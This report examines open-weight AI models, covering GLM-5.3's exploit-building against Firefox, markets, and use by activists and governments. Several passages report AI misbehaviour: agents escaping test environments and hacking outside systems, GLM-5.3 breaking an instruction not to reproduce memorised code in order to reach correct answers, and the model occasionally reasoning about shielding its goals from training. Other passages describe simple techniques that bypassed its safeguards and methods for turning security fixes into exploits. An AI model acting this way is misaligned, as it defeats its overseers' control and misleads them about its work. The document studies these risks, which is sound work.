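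Researchers can safely test a whole cyberattack on their own machines. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has had more of this testing than most open-weight models. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

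Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the web browser Firefox. Firefox's code is public, so when its maker, Mozilla, fixes a flaw, anyone can read the fix before users receive it. An attacker can use the fix to identify the flaw and exploit it in the version people are still running. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this period the patch gap. In the past, few attackers had the time and expertise to use it.

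The researchers tested GLM-5.3 against six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and for each version gave it only information available when that version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

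This is strong evidence that the model can do the work, but there are reasons not to read it as six independent successes by an amateur:

- Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, yet they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An amateur would have to do some of that too.
- The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder.
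- Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 on them. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better-directed attempt.

Closed models could do this kind of work earlier. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from 8 of them. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish that code.

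A success rate per fix understates the danger, because an attacker needs only one of the fixes in a release to work. If a model can exploit a fraction *p* of fixes, and its chances with each are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* fixes gives it a way in is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Mythos Preview's rate was 8/18, or 44 per cent, so with five fixes it would have a 95 per cent chance of exploiting at least one. A weaker model that could exploit only 20 per cent of fixes would have an 89 per cent chance with ten. A model can therefore be much less likely than the best one to exploit any single fix, yet almost as dangerous to a browser that fixes many flaws at once.

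### What safeguards add

Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined the model's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do.

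Anthropic sells the models that did well in this comparison, but other testers got similar results with GLM-5.3. Epoch's researchers described their Firefox attack as a security exercise and met no refusals. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular also met none when it gave the model 13 attack scenarios.

Stronger refusals would have made less difference than these figures suggest, since anyone who downloads the model can train them away. The important comparison is between GLM-5.3 without safeguards and a closed model with them. Anthropic found that its public models can also build exploits when it turns off their safeguards. So the release gave attackers access to a kind of ability that already existed, and its marginal risk depends on how well the closed developers had been keeping that ability from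 attackers.

### What the patch gap shows about the defence delay

The earlier example assumed that cyber defences catch up with a new capability in three months. The Firefox results suggest that the real delay can be longer, although programmers can fix a single flaw within days.

GLM-5.3 can turn fixes into exploits, so the danger returns with every new fix. To end it, Mozilla has to change how it delivers fixes, for example by keeping them private until they are ready to ship. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, around the end of August. Firefox was still vulnerable in late October, more than six months after the capability had appeared in Mythos Preview, a closed model. In the terms of the earlier model, the defence delay *B* was longer than the lag *L*, so the capability was publicly available before Firefox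 was protected against it.

Faster updates help, but weekly ones may not be enough. Suppose a fix becomes public just after one weekly release and reaches users in the next. If an attacker needs 12 to 48 hours to build an exploit, users are exposed for 5 to 6.5 days. Those who install the update late are exposed for longer. Mozilla has long allowed for these users. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix.

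Browsers are relatively easy to defend because they have well-funded security teams and update themselves. A programmer who writes at jyn.dev argues that getting fixes installed is now harder than finding flaws. Old equipment that nobody updates could go years without a fix.

Biology has no close equivalent to a weekly software update. A six-month lag would be enough for Mozilla to change its release schedule, but it gives a vaccine manufacturer very little time if a biological defence would take years, as Amodei expects. Cyber defences take less time than biological ones, but even for them the lag was too short in this case.

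### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Defenders can also use these models, and they have made the largest documented gains so far. After Mozilla got access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Fasano and colleagues write that the companies in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

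Those defenders had a closed model months before attackers had anything similar. Their success is good evidence for giving defenders a head start, but weaker evidence for giving everyone the same model at once. Z.ai gave selected security partners a two-week head start.

GLM-5.3's strengths might suit defenders, who mostly need to find flaws rather than exploit them as attackers must. According to KrASIA, Z.ai considers the model better at reviewing code and finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply or carrying out a whole attack. In Z.ai's tests, it beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses.

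Some of that skill at finding flaws may come from memory. Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. Pogorelec reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, though in some of these the memorised code only confirmed something the model had already found. A company that scans its own private code can't count on the model remembering the correct version.

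Who gains most from an open release also depends on which models people could already use. Mozilla already had Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 probably added little to its defences. A small company outside Glasswing gained more. In June, the security company Graphistry called the earlier GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Criminals whom the closed developers had turned away also gained. A small company also needs staff to act on what a scan finds, and Mozilla credits its own results to both better models and better techniques for directing them.

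None of these tests gives the same model to both sides and measures who wins, and Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a well-staffed defender with early access can fix flaws faster than before, but that an attacker with an open model has the advantage in the days between a fix and its delivery.

### Smooth scores and sudden dangers

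A joint test of Kimi K3 by two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), suggests that a model slightly behind the frontier can be much less dangerous than the best model, which would mean that danger does not rise steadily with capability.

One part of the test gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The testers recorded how far each model got towards the most severe outcome, which was running arbitrary code on the target. The other part was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used before.

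| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited at the highest severity | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Completed network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

K3 never reached the outcome that matters most to an attacker, which its overall score on the exploit test doesn't show. That score was 32 per cent, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in June. Someone who saw only the general rankings, where K3 was close to the public frontier, would have overestimated how dangerous it was in this respect. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table compares the models' abilities, not what a member of the public could get each one to do.

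Even the one-in-ten success rate in the network attack may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 give a 90 per cent chance. But the simulation had no defenders, and those on a real network might notice the first failure. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in.

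Closed models made a jump in capability in the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that older benchmarks partly hid the size of the jump because several models were already close to the maximum score. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured between open and closed models did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

GLM-5.3 largely did so within weeks. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent on the same exploit test, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites a comparison in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

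The two GLM models have the same base, so the improvement came from further training, which Axios reports included practice at finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have trained it similarly. Testing only the released model would have missed that possibility. This is the main reason to copy OpenAI's approach with gpt-oss and test what a model can do after further training.

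These results suggest that open models can be dangerous even when they are not close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, yet it could still compromise a browser with 200 million users. The danger does appear to increase as open models improve, since GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome and a better model might succeed. But it increases in steps that depend on what the model can do and which vulnerabilities its targets have fixed, so an open model can cross a dangerous threshold while closed models are still well ahead of it.

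### Models that nobody supervises

Uncontrolled deployment depends on different abilities from misuse. AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) divides them into four: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model AISI tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. It could rent machines and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that no model it tested posed a credible threat of copying itself without help, but that this could change soon.

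Those results are from April 2025 and are badly out of date. By November 2025, an open-weight model had matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon in METR's tests. Public closed models can now handle tasks about 27 times as long, so a failure to keep a copy running in 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Releasing the weights also removes one of the four obstacles, because an agent built on GLM-5.3 can download them, while a closed model would have to steal its own from a guarded server. Computing power may be harder to get, since the largest open models need expensive machines that someone would notice missing. Smaller versions need less, and jyn.dev reports that people with modest savings can run GLM-5.3-flash day and night.

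The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was one of several to escape a test environment in the summer of 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions that Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases in which agents escaped and hacked into outside systems. The researchers' case involved Kimi K3. In all these cases, containment failed during tests, and nothing suggests that any of the agents kept itself running for long.

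The harm an unsupervised model does also depends on how it behaves. In one of Irregular's tests, researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the correct answers. Irregular warned that rewarding models only for correct answers could train them to break instructions, and advised operators to monitor a model's reasoning as well as its results. Nobody can require a person running the model at home to follow that advice.

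Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published in October 2026, that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour during training will affect later models. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, so a model that understands this could act to protect its present goals from change. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

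Such a trait matters more in an open-weight model, because Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.3 if its goals turned out to be bad. People will also fine-tune it and train other models on its outputs, and some of them may unknowingly pass the trait on. A model that behaves well to avoid being changed might also seem corrected when its goals are the same as before.

Outside researchers can examine and retrain GLM-5.3 to see what changes the trait, which is some compensation. Apollo saw the reasoning only occasionally, so it is an early sign of a possible problem, not evidence that the model is pursuing its own goals.

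### From test results to recorded harm

By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, sees this as evidence against calls to ban open models. It does suggest that the ability to attack cheaply doesn't lead directly to a wave of attacks. Criminals need a reason to change methods that already work, and they have to find a way to make money from stolen files.

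But a month is short, and this kind of attack would be hard to trace to a model. When someone misuses a closed model, the developer may find the conversation in its records. Most of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for real attacks with AI comes from AI companies' own security analyses. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine, so victims might find the malicious web page without learning whether a person or GLM-5.3 wrote it.

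Some people seem interested in misusing open-weight models. In June, a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Neither piece of evidence shows how much damage people have done with these models.

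The best-documented harm from open weights is still synthetic sexual imagery. People make it with modified image generators, which don't need to be nearly as capable as the most advanced models.

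## Market evidence: do trailing models restrain leading developers?

Open-weight models can do harm while they trail the frontier. The market is the easiest place to study whether trailing models can also restrain a leading developer, because customers leave a record of what they use and what they pay.

### Four restraints and the lag each one allows

The most obvious restraint is on price. A customer will pay more for a closed model only if it is worth more, or if leaving is a nuisance. The most a developer can charge that customer is therefore

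*p* + *v* + *s*,

where *p* is the cost of using an open model instead, *v* is the extra value the customer gets from the closed one, and *s* is the cost of switching.

Suppose an open model would cost a company $1,000 a month, and switching to it from a closed model would cost the equivalent of another $300 a month. If the company only summarises support calls, the closed model might be worth an extra $200, so its developer can charge at most $1,500. If the company designs chips and the open model keeps making mistakes, the closed model might be worth an extra $20,000, which raises the limit to $21,300 even though the open model is no older. An open model could be a year or more behind and still hold down prices for routine work, but a lag of a few months may be too long for the hardest work.

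*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that even a credible alternative with no market share limits what a closed provider can charge, because customers could switch to it.

Open models are also a fallback if a developer cuts off access. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers could switch to other closed models. If every American provider cut someone off, that person would have only open models left, so a year-old one might be good enough. A business that sells a product built on the newest abilities would need an open model no more than a few months behind.

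A customer who wants freedom from a developer's rules needs a model that can do whatever the rules forbid. A novelist whose closed model refuses to write violent scenes can use quite an old model instead. A security researcher who wants working exploits needs a model recent enough to write them. Criminals want the same model for the same reason, so this restraint is the hardest of the four to separate from misuse.

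Finally, rivals can build products on open weights. These companies need open models with the shortest lag, because they compete directly with the leaders and adapting a model takes time. If an open model is three months behind at release and a company spends two months adapting it, the product starts five months behind unless the company's own training makes up the difference.

### Who has switched, and for what

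In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They concluded that start-ups and large companies were increasingly adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

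The investigation looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model.

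Airbnb's uses are routine work that a trailing model can handle. Cursor, which competes with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, built Composer 2 on open weights. Buyers may not know when a product is built this way. The public learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an independent developer identified it.

Fortune (2026) reports that Lindy, a start-up, switched entirely from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's, and that DoorDash's chief technology officer called a Moonshot model better and cheaper.

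The chairmen chose their cases to illustrate a danger, so the cases can't show how common such use is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports a broader finding from the investigation, that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the preceding year's downloads from the leading website for open models. But people download many models they never use.

Usage data come mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models. It measures usage in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compiled these estimates for *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*:

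| Week beginning | All usage (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (trillion tokens) | Share held by those closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies' share fell by almost two-thirds in six months, even though use of their models nearly tripled. Much of the remaining usage went to Chinese developers' models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites Bloomberg's estimate that Chinese models handled about 60 per cent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter.

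A share of tokens is not a share of money. One study that Taboga cites found that closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025, while open ones cost $0.23. At those prices, a 23 per cent share of tokens would bring in about 71 per cent of spending:

(0.23 × 1.86) / (0.23 × 1.86 + 0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 0.71.

This is only a rough guide, because prices have changed since and the other 77 per cent of tokens includes some closed models.

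OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Its users can change models easily, so they are among the most likely to switch, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a single host of open models, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, nearly five times OpenRouter's daily total in July.

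They also put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. Moonshot's was about $300 million in June, less than 0.5% of that. The comparison understates the importance of Moonshot's models, because customers can run them without paying Moonshot. But it fits the OpenRouter figures, in which the leading closed developers have lost much of their share of volume but probably kept most of the money.

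### Did open releases bring prices down?

Prices have fallen fastest for the cheapest models, which are the easiest to replace. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, used 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 to estimate that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.5 years for mid-priced ones. Prices for flagship models, which cost more than $5 per million input tokens, showed almost no trend. We would expect this pattern if open models limited prices for ordinary work but not for the hardest work.

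However, the flat trend is partly a product of Du's method, which used price as one criterion for grouping the models. A flagship model that became cheap enough would move into a lower group, so the flagship group could never show a large fall in price.

Du also found that the decline sped up around May 2024. That month OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and DeepSeek launched its open-weight V2 at $0.14. In July OpenAI launched GPT-4o-mini at $0.15. Du writes that each major open release triggers price cuts by closed competitors, but doesn't test this separately from other causes. GPT-4o-mini's price may have been a response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had closed rivals too. Du also attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design, which would have let developers charge less in any case.

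In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10. But in February it released GPT-4.5 at $75, and that spring it charged $10 for o3. In the eighteen months after R1 came out, the price of Anthropic's leading model rose from $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $10 for Fable 5. Fable 5 can do far more, so customers may be getting better value, but cheap open models did not stop Anthropic from charging more for its best model.

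Customers' behaviour supports the same conclusion. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, found that a model priced 10 per cent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and that closed models kept the high-value tasks. The study compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so it doesn't show how customers would respond if one developer cut its price. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites other research in which open models' share of one marketplace varied with their relative price and capability. This correlation suggests real competition but doesn't establish it.

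Björkegren also looked at financial markets around 47 model releases. Shares in American technology companies closely associated with AI may have done worse around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy to be sure.

Better evidence would come from comparing closed models that suddenly faced an equally good open rival with similar closed models that did not, but none of these studies does that. Open models have clearly taken a large share of cheap, high-volume work. They probably helped to lower its price, but nobody has measured by how much. There is also no sign that they have reduced the leaders' total revenue. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that nearly all of Anthropic's $65 billion came after May 2025, while open models were catching up faster than before.

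### Kimi K3 and the price of being close

The open model Kimi K3 came near the frontier when it debuted in July 2026. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares what Artificial Analysis paid to run all its tests on each model.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running all the tests | Tokens per second |
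|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about twice as many tokens as the typical model. As a result, it was only 29 per cent cheaper than Sol on the same set of tests, and it ran half as fast. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, cost less than a third as much as K3 and ran five times as fast.

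For jobs that both open models could do, the older one, GLM-5.2, put more pressure on the leaders' prices than K3 did. K3 had the advantage on harder work, where GLM-5.2 was not a substitute. The argument's first premise, that an open-weight model provides a check only when it is close to the frontier, is therefore wrong about prices for routine work, though it looks stronger for difficult work.

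Investors seem to have thought that K3 threatened other open developers most. From 15 to 17 July, shares in Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, fell 35 per cent, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17 per cent. Contracts for betting on the future value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2 and 5 per cent respectively, but they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges with few participants, so they are a poor measure of investors' views. Company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came over the same days, and Taboga does not claim to separate K3's effect from theirs.

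The market had reacted differently to DeepSeek's R1, with NVIDIA's shares falling 17 per cent over a few days in January 2025. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, which suggested that developers might need fewer chips. Moonshot made no such claim for K3, which gave buyers another supplier at close to the existing price.

The leading developers visibly responded to K3 by improving their products. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the index, and Google released a fast new model. K3 also led officials in Washington to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

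### One copy is not a million

Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, calculates that K3 needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory even in its compressed format. Holding it would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so the minimum cost is about $300,000. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that. A thousand such installations would cost about $300 million, as much as Moonshot was earning in a year.

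Even Moonshot had too few computers to serve everyone who wanted K3. Such shortages also make open models less useful as a fallback. If a leading developer shut off its service, one customer could easily move to a host that runs K3, but the hosts might not have enough computers to take all of the developer's customers at once.

Training the next model takes still more resources. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three of its training tools along with the weights. These help other skilled developers, who still need their own data and chips. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while Du uses an estimate of $340 million for GPT-4.5. A good team can apparently follow the leaders for much less than the leaders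 spend, but most people who download weights cannot do even that.

### Who gains when models are free

AI's dependence on hardware is one reason to doubt that open release spreads power at all. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, object that claims about openness often ignore how concentrated the industry is and wrongly apply ideas from free software to AI. A programmer can run and change most free software on an ordinary laptop, but a large AI model needs expensive machines, and a few companies make the chips and own the big data centres. Openness can therefore leave those companies' power untouched, and may even add to it.

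Free open-weight models could add to concentrated power because they create demand for whatever people need to run them. Taboga describes how this happened with open-source software, when Amazon built a profitable cloud business around programs it did not own. Something similar may be happening in AI. NVIDIA took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, while the use of open models soared. Closed models run on NVIDIA's chips too, so open models can't explain the whole increase, but cheaper models clearly haven't hurt the company.

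Open models can also leave the companies that build on them dependent on large developers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) points out that leading developers often release a smaller version of their best model, or an old one, and withhold the training data. Even a successful rival may not stay independent. Taboga lists the data that programmers generate in Cursor among the assets that xAI, a closed developer, has after its recent acquisitions.

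People who use open models can choose who runs them. When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, any company with suitable chips could offer it, so competition kept its price near the cost of renting those chips, whatever DeepSeek wanted to charge. Airbnb's use of Qwen in 2026 is another example. Airbnb runs the models on American servers and has no contract with Alibaba, so Alibaba can't raise the price or end the service. If the server provider did either, Airbnb could move the same model to another provider.

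DoorDash told the House investigators that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that is embedded in a larger system might take six months. Open-weight models can evidently still be slow to replace. But a customer can move an open-weight model to another host and keep everything built around it, which isn't possible with Claude after leaving Anthropic.

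Hosts can also provide some of what banks and hospitals need but can't get from the weights alone, such as a contract, data protection and someone to accept liability. An American host running Moonshot's model might be able to offer an American hospital terms that the hospital's lawyers would accept, even if Moonshot could not.

Both sides of this dispute can be right because they are talking about different companies. Being able to choose among hosts makes customers less dependent on a model's developer, but it does much less to weaken NVIDIA, which supplies many of the hosts. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market for model services fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, and that the four largest providers' combined share fell from about 95 to 81 per cent. Du had no sales figures to work from, and the estimates don't cover chips.

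### Will anyone keep publishing?

Customers can keep the open models they have, but a check that relies on open models staying close behind the leading ones needs new releases, and a few companies decide whether to publish them. OpenAI has already reversed its policy twice. Björkegren recounts that it released its first GPT model openly in 2018, published GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and withheld the weights of GPT-3. OpenAI cited the danger of misuse, while other observers noted that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. In August 2025 it published weights again with gpt-oss.

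Other American companies have moved both toward and away from open release. NVIDIA introduced its Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 and published training data for some of its models as well as weights. Google continues to publish small Gemma models alongside its closed ones. Meta had begun to waver on open release by mid-2025, and Techstrong.it describes American developers in general as more selective about it than before. When the House chairmen published their findings on 20 November 2026, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the independent ranking they used, behind six Chinese models. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later.

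Companies have different reasons to publish open models. NVIDIA and Amazon sell what people need to run a model, so giving one away can pay for itself. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, is in a similar position, and its shares barely moved when K3 came out. Moonshot and Zhipu have fewer other products to sell. Every open release makes their services easier to replace, and Zhipu's fall in July suggests that investors recognized this. Zhipu still published GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

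Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether the Chinese developers' business strategies will work in the long run. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. The committees' chairmen see this as a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent and then charge them more. They note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

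The chairmen want to convince Congress of a threat, and companies trying to catch up would also be likely to charge low prices and release open weights. Whatever the motive, the Chinese government could probably order an end to most of the supply of near-frontier open models. American customers who switch to these models would therefore replace some of their dependence on a few domestic companies with dependence on the Chinese government's decisions.

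Such an order would affect each of the four restraints differently. Airbnb could keep summarising support calls with the Qwen models it already has. A company like Anysphere would fall further behind with every new closed model, and might have to go back to buying from its competitors within months. The restraint that needs the shortest lag is therefore the most vulnerable to a developer or government changing its mind.

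### What a lag of months leaves alone

Open models now trail the leading closed models by about three to six months. At that lag, they give leading developers good reason to keep prices low for routine work, and they make it harder to lock in customers who don't need the best model. They also put some pressure on prices for difficult work, but each new closed model restores much of the leader's advantage. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

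All of this pressure comes from customers who might leave, so it does not apply when a developer uses a model privately. The period before release can last months. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Developers spend some of that time on safety tests, but their staff can use the model in the meantime to speed up the company's own research or plan its next products.

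Competition might still shorten these periods. When Anthropic released Opus 5 just after K3 appeared, some commentators guessed that American developers keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival gets close. Taboga finds no public evidence for this. If it is true, an open model near the frontier can push a developer to release a private model, but one that trails by a year probably can't. Even then, the developer would release the model only if it expected to earn more by selling it than by keeping it. A company whose private model was doing most of its research might accept the lost sales and keep the model private.

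## Case evidence: do trailing models restrain governments?

Customers restrain a developer by being able to leave, but citizens can rarely leave their government, which can also compel people in ways that no company can. If open-weight models restrain governments at all, they must do it differently, perhaps by letting people work where the state can't see them, or by giving a country models it can still use when another country cuts off its access to AI.

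### Citizens and their own government

Alex Gladstein makes the activists' case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. Gladstein has spent two years helping the Human Rights Foundation teach civil-liberties groups to use AI. The essay opens with an imaginary dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses a closed model, its developer can read her questions, a government can later ask the company for them, and a spy or dishonest employee could steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, the plan stays there. Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which rules out billions of people, though some closed models have free versions.

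In the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of campaigners, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists create software just by telling an AI agent what they want. They have made museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

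Most of this work doesn't need a frontier model. According to METR's figures, a model a year behind the frontier can complete tasks that take a skilled person nearly three hours. An activist could build a museum website or an app for prisoners' families by splitting the work into tasks of that size.

The security tools are different because someone will try to break them. Police with a better model could find mistakes that the activist's model missed in a protest app, and one mistake might expose everyone who uses the app. For this kind of work, an activist needs a model nearly as good as the police's, which fits the argument's first premise.

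For now, hardware limits activists more than the lag does. Gladstein admits that running models locally is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't power the agents activists need. The essay doesn't identify the models used in its examples, so some may have been closed. An activist could rent a larger open-weight model from a host, but the host could then read the questions. The activist could still choose whom to trust, and a host in another country may be harder for the local police to reach.

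The police can download the same models. A security service could presumably use one to summarise intercepted conversations, as Airbnb does with support calls. This is routine, high-volume work, for which a cheap trailing model is good enough. The state also has the phone records and camera footage to feed into it, and far more computing power. Little is publicly known about how police forces use open-weight models, and they have good reason to keep this use secret.

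How much each side gains from public weights depends on what else it could use. Chinese police can already buy AI from Chinese developers, so they probably gain little. A poorer authoritarian state that American companies won't serve might gain a great deal. Without a local model, the activist may have no private AI at all.

Gladstein's examples show that open-weight models can help individual activists do more work in private, but not that any government behaved differently as a result. The imaginary protest does force the authorities to respond, but a real protest eventually has to become public, and the police can then film everyone who comes.

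A government can block a site like Hugging Face, although Gladstein also writes that nobody can stop people from downloading a model from one. Hugging Face now belongs to NVIDIA, according to the essay, so a US order to one American company could cut off the main source of new models. Activists could still copy the models they already had and share them on a memory stick.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

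The US order of June 2026 is the best-documented case of a government withdrawing AI from countries that depend on its companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

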